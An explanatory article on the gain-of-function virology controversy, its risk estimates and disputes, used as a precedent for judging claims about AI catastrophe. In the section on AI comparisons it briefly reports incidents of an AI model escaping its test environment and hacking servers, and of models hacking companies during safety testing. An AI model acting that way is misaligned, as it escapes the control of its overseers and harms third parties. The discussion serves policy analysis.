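# The gain-of-function controversy as a precedent for polarized claims about AI catastrophe

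## What was the gain-of-function controversy, and why is AI compared with it?

The gain-of-function controversy is a dispute over experiments that could make viruses more dangerous to people. It began in 2011, when word spread that two teams of virologists had altered a bird-flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. Supporters said the work would help governments prepare for a pandemic, while opponents said it could start one. Until COVID-19, most of the argument was among scientists and officials. After that it became a fight between American political parties, and in July 2026 the US government prohibited federal funding for the experiments it classes as dangerous.

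People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) have taken an interest in this history because the two disputes are similar. Some researchers say that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, could cause a very large number of deaths. Others, often with the same training, think the danger is remote or imaginary. Everyone else has to decide which researchers to believe about an event that nobody has seen.

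### What the term covers

In its widest sense, gain-of-function research means any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger property. Schmidt (2021), in *Gain-of-function research*, points out that farmers have arguably done something similar for thousands of years by breeding plants. Virologists use the term for a broad range of experiments, many of them low-risk, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*. The controversy is about a much smaller group of experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who sat on the government panel that reviewed the ferret papers, told Undark that perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world do such work.

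US officials have tried to define this group using other terms. A potential pandemic pathogen is a microbe likely both to spread efficiently among people and to cause serious disease. The 2017 federal rules covered "enhanced" potential pandemic pathogens, which researchers had made more transmissible and deadly, and did not mention gain of function. The 2026 policy revived the older phrase, using "dangerous gain-of-function research" for the category that federal money may no longer support.

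Loose wording matters here because money and blame depend on it. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul accused Anthony Fauci, then director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, of having funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, China, during a federal pause on such funding. Fauci denied that the experiments were gain-of-function research. The pause applied to influenza viruses and to the SARS and MERS viruses, two coronaviruses that cause severe respiratory disease. The Wuhan researchers had worked with a bat virus about 90 percent genetically similar to the SARS virus. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a critic of the research, told Schmidt that the pause covered the whole group of SARS-like viruses. Fauci's institute replied that among coronaviruses it covered only SARS and MERS themselves. Schmidt found no consensus among scientists about who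 was right. (Whether the experiments had any connection with the pandemic is a separate question, and no definition can answer it.)

The virologist Stanley Perlman told Schmidt that nobody has ever done a gain-of-function experiment under the strictest definition, which is making a virus more virulent or transmissible in humans. Simon Wain-Hobson, a microbiologist at the Pasteur Institute and a long-standing opponent of the riskiest work, rejects this sort of argument and insists in *Headwinds and harm* that the controversy was only ever about the dangerous kind of experiment. In practice, officials found it hard to separate dangerous work from the rest. After the 2014 pause, funders froze all of Andrew Pekosz's laboratory work on seasonal influenza at Johns Hopkins University, although he says he was not proposing to create a new virus.

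### The ferret experiments

H5N1 is a bird-flu virus that people occasionally catch from infected poultry. About 60 percent of the people known to have caught it died. Fauci and Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), thought that figure was probably too high, because mild cases tend to go unreported. The virus had not caused a pandemic because it did not pass easily between people.

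Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo wanted to know whether bird flu could become able to spread through the air between mammals. Each led a team that altered the virus and tested it in ferrets, which catch and spread influenza much as people do. Both teams produced a form that spread through the air between the animals. Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and protests began when the manuscripts reached scientific journals, as Scientific American's *Deadly Pandemic Bird Flu Details Finally Are Made Public* recounts.

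A flu strain as deadly as H5N1 and as contagious as seasonal flu would be a potential pandemic pathogen, and two laboratories now held strains that might be close to that. Critics first worried that terrorists would use the papers as instructions. A longer-lasting worry was that a laboratory worker would accidentally catch the virus and carry it out of the building. Both teams worked at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), the second-highest of four standard levels of laboratory containment and one below the level used for Ebola and smallpox.

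It is less clear how close the altered viruses came to threatening people. None of the ferrets that caught the virus through the air died, and Fauci and Collins cautioned that a strain adapted to ferrets might not behave the same way in humans.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, the panel of experts that advises the US government on such research, first recommended that the journals leave out some details. In early 2012 it reconsidered and voted in favor of publishing both papers. *Nature* printed Kawaoka's in May and *Science* printed Fouchier's in June. Fauci, whose institute had paid for the research, told reporters that the benefits far outweighed the risk. Imperiale found the public-health argument for publication compelling, but he remembered sitting exhausted in an airport after the vote and wondering what would follow if something bad happened.

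### From a funding pause to a prohibition

The dispute might have faded if US government laboratories had not had a series of accidents in the summer of 2014. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its employees to anthrax, and it mistakenly shipped a dangerous flu virus. Vials of smallpox were found in a storeroom at the NIH. None of these incidents involved gain-of-function research, but they made it harder to argue that good laboratories do not have accidents.

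- October 2014: The Obama administration paused new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause affected 18 laboratories, and the advisory board was debating its merits that same month, as Serebrov (2014), in *Researchers warn of public cost of moratorium on GOF funding*, reported.
- 2017: The government lifted the pause. A committee in the Department of Health and Human Services, whose members were anonymous, would now review proposals involving enhanced potential pandemic pathogens.
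- 2020: COVID-19 spread around the world. Some people suspected an accident connected with research (the lab-leak hypothesis) and others held that the virus had reached people from animals without one (the natural-spillover hypothesis); nobody has settled the matter.
- May 2024: The Biden administration issued a policy to strengthen oversight of high-risk biological research.
- May 2025: President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It told agencies to end support for certain gain-of-function research abroad and to suspend other federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research until new rules were ready, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).
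- July 2026: The government prohibited federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research and set up risk-based oversight for other work in the life sciences.

Kelle and Dando (2026), in *Gain-of-function virology as dual-use research of concern*, see two kinds of politics in this sequence. At first the authorities treated the danger as diffuse and left scientists largely to govern themselves, which the two political scientists call "riskification". The argument over the origin of COVID-19 led to a shift to "threatification", in which presidents and Congress treated the danger as immediate and adopted legally binding restrictions. By then a person's view of the origin had also become a sign of party identity, as The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* observes.

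### Why nobody could settle it

A catastrophic-risk claim is a claim that an activity has some chance, perhaps a small one, of killing people on a very large scale. Opponents of the ferret experiments made such a claim, and so do people who warn that advanced AI could cause a disaster of that size. These claims are hard to test in the usual ways.

An insurer can estimate the risk of house fires by counting past fires, but a catastrophe that is very rare or has never happened leaves few or no cases to count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a critic puts the chance of a research programme starting a pandemic at one in a thousand each year, and a defender puts it at one in a million. The chance of ten years without a pandemic from the programme is about 99 percent on the critic's figure and 99.999 percent on the defender's. Ten such years would therefore give almost no reason to prefer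 either figure, although the critic's is a thousand times the defender's.

People estimate the risk of a pandemic from indirect evidence, such as how often workers in other laboratories catch the microbes they handle, combined with a series of assumptions. Small disagreements about these assumptions multiply, which is how two estimates for the same accident came to differ by a factor of millions. The benefits are no easier to measure, because they depend on whether a similar virus would have arisen naturally. Derek Smith, a Cambridge scientist who studied that question for H5N1, compared it to predicting an earthquake. The evolutionary biologist Jesse Bloom told Schmidt that it is very hard to do a risk-benefit analysis of an experiment that could accidentally cause a global pandemic.

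Expert judgement would normally fill the gap, but if only a dozen laboratories do the work, the people who know most about its hazards are mostly the people whose grants and reputations depend on it. They may still be right, and an outsider who distrusts them may simply know less about how a containment laboratory runs. But *Lab leaks happen, and not just in China*, an opinion article by a scientist, argues from the history of the ferret work that scientists will not confront laboratory safety seriously unless someone forces them to.

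Because the evidence is so limited, it matters a great deal who bears the burden of proof. The National Academies' workshop summary *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015) describes two options. Scientists could have to prove that an experiment is needed, which would stop every doubtful case, or they could proceed until the government shows that it is unacceptable, which would let every doubtful case go ahead. Neither virology nor, in the case of AI, computer science can determine which default is right.

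### Who compares AI with this history

The comparison surged in the summer of 2026, partly because news about AI risk and gain-of-function research coincided. In July an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The newsletter *Five Things* (2026) listed three events from one week at the end of that month: Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies during safety testing, employees of the leading AI laboratories asked Washington to help them slow down, and the Department of Health and Human Services banned dangerous gain-of-function research.

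Joe Borelli, a former minority leader of the New York City Council, drew the parallel four weeks later in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026). He wrote that AI has already had its own version of lab leaks. He wants the government to require companies to report adverse AI incidents, and to extend an existing order on cyber threats to systems that companies use only internally. He also thinks the country may eventually need speed limits and brakes for AI development, which would require some agreement with China. But he opposes a ban, and argues that the government should not copy the "extreme approach" of the July policy on viruses for AI.

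Borelli writes as though gain-of-function research caused the pandemic, which nobody has established. His proposal doesn't need that premise, since the accidents of 2014 are reason enough to want incident reports. A larger problem is that the government stopped the virus experiments by withdrawing its own money, whereas AI companies run mostly on private money, so a ban on federal funding would barely affect them.

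*What went wrong* (Gold, 2026), a CNN report on the Hugging Face break-in, opens with a similar contrast. Biologists who study dangerous viruses work under strict rules against leaks, but no such rules exist for AI agents. *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026), a satire by the virologist Angela Rasmussen, retells the year's AI incidents as a story about competing virus laboratories whose creations keep escaping, and imagines the public demanding outside oversight. She says virology already has such oversight, while AI companies regulate themselves and then lecture virologists about safety. Her criticism of the AI companies is fair. But she also says virologists are not allowed to take catastrophic risks, which critics of the ferret experiments dispute. They questioned whether the experiments should be done at all, and containment rules only govern how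 to do them.

Wain-Hobson compares the same two fields and judges AI more favorably. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models that included several cases of work on viruses, and some academics called the cases ordinary basic research. In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson welcomes a company flagging problem cases despite its stake in the matter, and contrasts it with the academics who backed Fouchier and Kawaoka. One reason for caution with the analogy is that he and Rasmussen each use it to continue an argument they were already having about virology.

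In *Regulate or die!*, Honigsbaum (2026) sees a similarity between the AI warnings and the earlier fears about gain-of-function research, but says he cannot judge whether the AI warnings are overblown. He thinks the biological risks are real but also easy to exaggerate.

Earlier comparisons were drier and in some ways more exact, because they compared specific practices. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) proposes treating large language models, the systems behind chatbots, somewhat as biologists treat research open to misuse, and likens the calls for an AI pause to the short moratorium on genetic engineering in the 1970s. Roberts, in the 2024 student project *Analogous Risks and Lessons for AI Model Red Teaming*, finds parallels between gain-of-function research and red teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses and unknown abilities.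 A forum post, *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, raises the question of whether the same intuitions should apply to research on abilities that no reasonable person would want an AI system to have, such as knowing whether it is being tested or in real use.

There is a good case for rejecting the analogy altogether. A pathogen attacks human bodies, which change slowly and which medicine understands fairly well. An AI system could do harm through computer networks, infrastructure or financial markets, few of which were built to withstand it. Biologists have standard containment levels, established channels for reporting disease and an international treaty against biological weapons. AI has little comparable, and a rule written for microbes may make no sense for software. The need to regulate research on viruses therefore doesn't by itself show that AI needs regulation.

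The argument is weaker when a historical comparison doesn't depend on the two technologies being similar. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how scholars compare AI with nuclear technology, finds that they often use the comparison in this way, for example to draw cautionary lessons. Although a language model is not much like a flu virus, the people arguing about each are in a similar position, so the gain-of-function case can be used in the same way.

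Their positions can be compared on four points. The first is estimating the probability of accidents, where the virologists' figures did not converge. The second is what happens when experts judge the risks of their own work. The third is whether people outside the field trust those experts, and what the experts do to earn or lose that trust. The fourth is the division of beliefs about risk by political party, which happened with viruses only after a pandemic had killed millions of people.

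## Why did two estimates of the same accident differ by a factor of millions?

Both estimates are of the probability that a worker in a containment laboratory catches an engineered flu virus, carries it out of the building and starts a pandemic. This is the probability that someone in the laboratory becomes infected, multiplied by the probability that one such infection spreads around the world.

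The higher estimate comes from *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014), an editorial published two months after the US government paused funding for the research. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, of the UPMC Center for Health Security, put the risk of an accident causing a pandemic at between 0.01 and 0.1 percent per laboratory-year, meaning one laboratory operating for one year. The lower estimate comes from *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, a letter of January 2015 by Fouchier, who had led the Rotterdam ferret experiments. He started from the same federal accident records but expected such an accident in his own laboratory less than once in 33 billion years.

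### Four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years

Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) had made the general case some months earlier in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They argued that even a moderate-sized programme of such experiments would put lives at substantial risk, and that research ethics allows this only if no safer method brings the same benefits. Lipsitch and Inglesby now set out the arithmetic and invited others to challenge it.

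US laboratories that hold "select agents", the dangerous microbes and toxins on a federal control list, report accidents to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). From 2004 to 2010 there were on average 292 such laboratories a year, or 2,044 laboratory-years in total. In that time the CDC learned of four infections in BSL-3 laboratories, a rate of about 0.2 percent per laboratory-year.

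The second number came from models. One research group had simulated what happens after a laboratory worker catches a transmissible flu virus, and put the risk of uncontrolled spread at about 10 to 20 percent. Lipsitch said in Harvard School of Public Health's *Q & A* that this was the only published estimate and that he would widen it to between 5 and 60 percent. The calculation is then short:

- Low end: 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 0.01 percent per laboratory-year.
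- High end: 0.002 × 0.60 = 0.0012, or about 0.1 percent per laboratory-year.

Records from the BSL-3 laboratories of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases provided a check on the estimate. Workers there had caught three infections in 634,500 hours of work, an infection risk of about 1 percent per full-time worker per year. That rate gives a pandemic risk of 0.05 to 0.6 percent per worker-year.

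Lipsitch and Inglesby then estimated the deaths. Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population. The share of infected people who die might be 1 percent if the virus had weakened, or 60 percent if it stayed as lethal as H5N1 appears to be in people. The journal first printed death tolls that were too low. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby, Moratorium on Research* (2015) gives the corrected range of 20 million to 1.6 billion deaths. Multiplying this range by the probability of a pandemic gives an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year.

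An expected toll is an average over everything that might happen. In almost every laboratory-year nobody would die, and in a very few tens of millions of people or more would die. When Lipsitch presented the figures at a symposium in Washington that December, Fouchier answered, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense". Rozell, a scholar of technology and society at Stony Brook University, recounts the exchange in a letter titled *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research*. Rozell thought the complaint was fair in one respect. A 0.1 percent chance of 999 deaths has the same expected toll as a 99.9 percent chance of one death, but the two are ethically different and call for different policies.

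### From 1 in 70,000 to once in 33 billion years

A month later Fouchier published his own numbers. He objected mainly that the federal records covered laboratories in general and did not account for the precautions in his. At Erasmus Medical Center, staff handled the viruses and the ferrets through airtight gloves fitted to sealed boxes. Low air pressure inside the boxes meant that a leak would draw air in rather than let virus out. Staff worked in pairs when handling the animals, and everyone had a vaccine matched to the virus. Anyone who might have been exposed took an antiviral drug and went into quarantine.

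He also changed the starting figure. None of the infections in the federal records involved a virus, so he put the rate for viruses at less than one infection over the whole period. He divided that by people instead of laboratories, using 70,000 person-years because about 10,000 people a year had access to select agents. He then reduced both halves of the calculation step by step.

| Step | Reduction | Result after this step |
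|---|---|---|
| **Chance that one worker becomes infected in a year** | | |
| Fewer than 1 viral infection in 70,000 person-years | | 0.000014 |
| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, trained staff | 10-fold | 0.0000014 |
| Vaccination, 65 percent effective | about 3-fold | 0.0000005 |
| Antiviral drug, 80 percent effective | 5-fold | 0.0000001 |
| **Chance that an infection spreads** | | |
| The critics' range | | 0.05 to 0.6 |
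| Vaccinated, treated workers shed less virus | 100-fold | 0.0005 to 0.006 |
| Quarantine | 100-fold | 0.000005 to 0.00006 |
| Ferret-adapted virus spreads less well in people | 2-fold | 0.0000025 to 0.00003 |

Multiplying the last line of each half gives a risk of at most 3 in a trillion per worker per year. Ten people had access to the facility, so the laboratory's risk was at most 3 in 100 billion a year, or once in 33 billion years. The low end of Fouchier's range gives once in 400 billion years. He called the risk negligible and pointed out that the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

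The two ranges differ by a factor of about 3 million at their nearest ends (0.0001 against 0.00000000003) and 400 million at their farthest. Their low ends differ by a factor of 40 million. The new starting figure accounts for a factor of only about 14, and the assumed safeguards and weaker spread in people account for the remaining factor of nearly 3 million. Of these, vaccination and drugs reduce the chance of infection by a factor of about 14, based on percentages from studies of ordinary flu patients. The rest is 10 × 100 × 100 × 2, four round numbers that Fouchier considered cautious.

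So the accident records hardly matter to the disagreement. It is nearly all about how much the precautions help.

### What the critics objected to

*Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, by the critics Lipsitch and Inglesby, came out on the same day as the letter. Some of their objections concern the starting figure. Seeing no events in n years does not show that the event happens less than once in n years. If its true probability is p per year, the chance of seeing none in n years is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. A clean record of n years is therefore compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with any rate from zero up to about 3/n. For 2,044 laboratory-years the upper limit is 0.15 percent, not far below the 0.2 percent that the critics had used. The right n must also be smaller than 2,044, because many of those laboratories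 worked on bacteria and could hardly have had a viral infection to report.

The rule works in both directions, though. Fouchier's very low rate is also inside the range, so a clean record can't refute him.

The tenfold reduction for containment is harder to check. Fouchier had written that nobody has exact figures for how well each measure works, and that he assumed a factor of at least ten. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that the measures deserve some credit but called the factor arbitrary, and thought it reckless to use a favorable guess in place of a measurement when the hazard is a pandemic. Most accidents in such laboratories come from human error. In *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019), Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calculated that human error caused 67 percent of BSL-3 incidents with potential exposures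 in one set of records and 79.3 percent in another. These figures don't establish the right factor, since training and working in pairs are also meant to prevent human error, but they suggest that better cabinets alone would not prevent most incidents.

Some of the protections may also have been counted twice. Workers in many of the laboratories behind the 0.2 percent figure already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so some of the four infections occurred despite those defenses. Subtracting the benefit of vaccines and drugs from that rate therefore counts it a second time. A similar problem applies to quarantine, because the simulation of how a laboratory infection spreads already included officials' attempts to contain any case they detected.

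Accidents can also happen outside the laboratory where the work is done. In the CDC's anthrax and flu accidents of 2014, and a later one with Ebola virus, infectious material left a BSL-3 laboratory because staff wrongly believed it was safe. People who received such a sample would have had no reason to wear special equipment or take drugs, and neither a vaccine for the sending laboratory's staff nor sealed cabinets like those in Rotterdam would have protected them.

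### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying the risk reductions from several safeguards is correct only if each safeguard works as well when the others have failed. If an electronic lock stops 99 percent of burglars and an alarm stops 99 percent of the rest, one in 10,000 gets through. But if the lock and alarm share a power supply, a single power cut disables both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and anyone who multiplies risk reductions has to check for it, whether the danger is a virus or an AI system.

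Fouchier's drugs and quarantine can fail together, because both begin only after somebody notices an exposure. He thought an exposure was unlikely to go unnoticed, since staff monitored the equipment electronically and by eye. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that past infections had sometimes spread before anyone detected them. In the published simulation, the chance of an infection going undetected was about 5 to 15 percent.

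Neither side worked out what this does to the result, but the sum is easy. Suppose that one infection in ten goes unnoticed. In those cases there is no quarantine and no drug. Keep the vaccine, which by the critics' best guess makes an infected person 1.7 times less infectious, and keep Fouchier's factor of 2 for a virus adapted to ferrets. At the low end of his range, the chance that an infection spreads becomes

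0.1 × 0.05 ÷ 1.7 ÷ 2 = about 0.0015

instead of 0.0000025. The other nine infections in ten add almost nothing. One assumption about detection has raised the figure nearly 600 times, and any further improvement to the quarantine would hardly lower it.

This correction doesn't make the overall risk large. The accident would happen about once in 700 million years at Fouchier's infection rate of one per million years for his laboratory, and about once in 340,000 laboratory-years at the critics' rate of 0.2 percent. His conclusion still holds if he is right about how rarely his staff become infected, but the evidence for that is the untested factor of ten and a starting rate that the 3/n rule doesn't support.

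The whole calculation could also be wrong. Lipsitch and Inglesby, following the philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues, pointed out that when a model yields an extremely small probability, the probability that the model contains a mistake may be much larger, and one has to allow for it. Suppose, for illustration, that Fouchier's model has a 999,999 in a million chance of being right, and that if it is wrong, the critics' lowest figure of 1 in 10,000 is correct. The one-in-a-million chance of error then contributes a risk of 1 in 10 billion per year, about three times Fouchier's entire estimate. No argument about cabinets and vaccines could justify that much confidence in the model, so "once in 33 billion years" can't be a reasonable estimate of the overall risk, even if every step behind it is plausible.

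### What can be said for Fouchier

The critics' figure may not have been right, because a national average can be a poor guide to an unusual facility like the one in Rotterdam. Fouchier reported that his vaccinated staff had antibody levels averaging 987 on a scale where about 40 normally counts as protection against seasonal flu. The CDC inspected the facility every three years, and the Dutch government also inspected it. Fouchier wrote that no laboratory had recorded an infection in ten years of transmission experiments on many flu strains. In response to people who blame the 1977 flu epidemic on a laboratory accident, he said that containment was poor at the time and that nobody knows what happened.

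The records may miss some infections. Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that underreporting is normal around the world, partly because many laboratories don't routinely test their workers' blood for signs of past infection. The American records also wouldn't include people in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan who had caught viruses in or from high-containment laboratories.

But the critics themselves had listed five reasons why their first figure might be too high. Most of this work takes place in laboratories with more protection than BSL-3 requires. Vaccines and drugs may lower the risk. An avian flu virus that could spread among people might kill fewer than 1 percent of those it infected. A virus that spreads among ferrets might not spread among people. And scientists might be able to build a virus that can't infect humans. The critics also gave reasons why the figure might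 be too low, including the weaker safety standards of some countries that might take up the research.

In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, Fouchier (2015) also conceded that the factor of ten needed further analysis, that vaccines are not readily available for some bird-flu strains, and that biosafety measures can't stop somebody from deliberately taking a virus out. He did not accept that the CDC incidents changed anything, because nobody had been infected in them. By April 2015 each side had admitted that its number could be wrong in the direction the other side claimed, but neither published a new estimate in the exchange.

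### If ferrets are a poor guide, the benefits shrink as well

Part of Fouchier's case was that his virus had adapted to ferrets and would probably spread less well in people. He also relied on the survival of the ferrets that caught it through the air, but Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that there were only six of them. With so few, the true death rate could be anything up to 46 percent. When researchers put the virus directly into the windpipe, all six ferrets died. (They also complained that Fouchier had earlier described the virus as far more dangerous.)

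The critics' more interesting reply was about the purpose of the experiments. Supporters said that the mutations found in ferrets would help health officials recognize dangerous viruses in nature, and the CDC had sent teams to Cambodia partly because H5N1 samples there carried such mutations. That use depends on ferrets being a good guide to humans. The critics argued that if only a quarter of the strains made in ferrets would be lethal and contagious in people, the risk from the experiments would fall to a quarter, which would still be very high if their estimate was right. But an official who relied on the mutations would be chasing a relatively harmless virus three times out of four, and might overlook a worse one. The 2009 pandemic strain lacked one of the best-known warning mutations, so a search for that mutation would have missed it.

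This argument is strong against anyone who uses doubts about ferrets to lower the risk but still counts the benefits in full, and weaker against a defender who values the experiments for basic knowledge. Fouchier compared ferrets to the mice that immunologists use to learn general principles, checking separately whether a result applies to people. Casadevall, Howard and Imperiale (2014), in *Reply to “Can limited scientific value of potential pandemic pathogen experiments justify the risks?”*, considered the experiments valuable because they had shown beyond doubt that highly pathogenic bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. Governments could respond with better drugs, vaccines and surveillance. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that sensible governments were already preparing for an H5N1 pandemic, and that they saw no change in those preparations after the experiments.

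Later research has narrowed the factual part of this dispute. Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans*, collected 240 estimates of how readily flu spreads in ferrets and humans. Differences in transmission between flu subtypes in ferrets explained 66 percent of the differences in humans. Ferrets are therefore a fairly good guide to flu in general, which makes both the dangers and the benefits of the research more credible. The relationship is less certain for a virus that researchers have bred to spread in ferrets.

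### Other people's estimates

Klotz and Edward Sylvester had estimated the risk before either of these papers. They assumed a 0.3 percent chance per year that a virus escapes from a given laboratory, and counted at least 42 laboratories working with dangerous flu, SARS or MERS viruses. Those assumptions, as Rozell recounts, give an 80 percent chance of at least one escape in 13 years. They later put the chance of a pandemic from such laboratories at 5 to 27 percent over ten years. These figures are much higher than 0.01 to 0.1 percent mostly because they cover many laboratories over many years.

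In *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, Klotz (2015) applied the same method to Fouchier's rate of infection. For 30 laboratories over ten years, the federal rate of 0.2 percent gives a 45 percent chance of at least one infection reaching the community, while Fouchier's rate gives 0.03 percent. Klotz argued that even a 0.03 percent chance is too high, because if one such infection in ten causes a pandemic, and a pandemic kills 140 million people, the expected toll is 4,200 deaths.

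Fouchier replied that only slightly more than a handful of laboratories did such work, and that the chance of an infection spreading was closer to 1 in 100,000 than 1 in 10. Using 1 in 100,000 in Klotz's calculation lowers the expected toll from 4,200 deaths to less than one. So the two men could have agreed about how often workers become infected and still disagreed about whether the experiments were acceptable.

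David Manheim, who has studied laboratory accidents, takes a position between the two sides. He thinks the risk per worker is at least ten times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated, since most accidents don't infect anyone and most infections don't spread. The first reason doesn't apply to their estimate, because they counted infections, not accidents. The second disputes their range of 5 to 60 percent for the chance that an infection spreads. Even at the low end of their per-worker figure, 10,000 people doing this work would cause five pandemics a year, which obviously doesn't happen. Manheim answers that very few people do this work, so the absence of those pandemics rules out less than it seems to. A risk ten times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's would still be more than ten million times Fouchier's.

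The government hoped an independent assessment would do better. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific finished its *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* in December 2015, and the advisory board began considering it the following month, according to NIH's *Compiled Written Public Comments to NSABB* (2016). Undark reports that the 1,021-page analysis gives probabilities for various kinds of accident. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes how the board's advice led to the review system that replaced the funding pause in 2017.

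Rozell predicted in July 2015 that no single assessment would produce a consensus. He thought an assessment might be most useful for getting everyone to use the same units, because some authors gave the risk per laboratory and others per worker, and some gave a single number while others gave a range.

### What better data could settle

Accident records that have become available since 2015 don't support a much lower infection rate for ordinary laboratories. In *The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise*, Klotz reviewed the federal reports for 2003 to 2017 and counted 10 to 14 infections that at first went undetected or unreported. These occurred over 4,067 facility-years, a rate of 0.25 to 0.34 percent. A separate set of reports to the National Institutes of Health gave a rate of 1.6 to 2.8 percent.

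He couldn't explain why the second rate was so much higher. Four of the thirteen infections used to calculate it were latent tuberculosis that never became active disease, and some institutions may have begun reporting only after something serious had happened. He also had to decide from brief descriptions which cases to include. None of the infections in the federal reports was human flu, so the records still provide little evidence about a flu laboratory with Rotterdam's precautions.

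Some of the old disagreements turn out to be small. Lipsitch and Inglesby had divided BSL-3 infections by the number of laboratories at all levels, because nobody had published separate totals. In a supplement on accident records, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives the BSL-3 share of registered laboratories as about 70 percent in December 2016. If the share was the same from 2004 to 2010, their rate rises from 0.2 to 0.28 percent, a negligible change when the estimates differ by a factor of millions. Klotz also counted the laboratories doing the work by searching the scientific literature from 2012 to 2018. He found at least 14, fewer than the 30 he had guessed and more than Fouchier's handful.

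Other data would matter more. Regular blood tests of laboratory staff would show how many infections go unnoticed, and the worked example above depends heavily on that number. Lipsitch and Inglesby asked for public records of losses and releases at each facility, which outsiders need to check a claim that one laboratory is ten times safer than another. Researchers could also measure how much particular precautions reduce exposures. Such evidence might shrink the gap from a factor of millions to hundreds or less, since most of it comes from a few factors that nobody has measured.

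A new virus has properties that nobody knows until someone makes it. Scientists can test whether a vaccine or drug works against an engineered strain only after the experiment, and they can't deliberately infect people to find out whether it spreads. A committee deciding beforehand whether to approve the experiment therefore has to guess at these properties.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as evidence. The critics thought the CDC's mistakes in 2014 showed that safety procedures fail even in excellent laboratories, while Fouchier saw them as incidents in other buildings that caused no infections. Both descriptions are accurate. They disagreed in a similar way about the benefits. Everyone at the 2014 symposium accepted that scientists couldn't yet predict a virus's behavior from its genes. Rozell noted that the critics concluded from this that the experiments had little practical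 use, while the supporters concluded that more experiments were necessary.

Rozell suggested putting less effort into the estimate and more into removing the hazard, for instance by using weakened viruses or studying mutations that make a virus less transmissible. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led the other ferret experiment, agreed at the symposium that such methods could replace some of the research. An experiment that doesn't use a potential pandemic virus can't release one, so its safety doesn't depend on whether the quarantine factor should be 100 or 1.

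## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be estimated any better?

The virologists began with a count of laboratory infections and disagreed mainly about what to multiply it by. Nobody has a comparable count for AI, so people estimate the probability by surveying AI researchers, holding forecasting tournaments, or relying on what developers report about their own systems. Surveys use each respondent's guess in place of an accident rate. Tournament forecasters also guess, but they have a record on other questions. Developers have test results and, since the summer of 2026, some real incidents, which are the closest AI equivalent to a list of laboratory infections.

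### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2016 survey asked about the long-run effect of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

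By 2023, one version of the question about AI risk was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median estimate of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

AI Impacts collected the newest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports that the median had doubled to 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. The doubling exaggerates the change in opinion, because a fairly small shift can move the median from 5 to 10 percent. In 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, had already put the chance at 10 percent or more. In the new survey, 51 percent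 did so across three wordings combined.

The low response rate is a bigger problem. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10 percent replied, so nobody knows what the rest think. People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it, but researchers at the frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues that AI Impacts drew on. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace says that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, asked a similar question beforehand, gave an average of 50.5 percent, which shows how far self-selection can skew an estimate.

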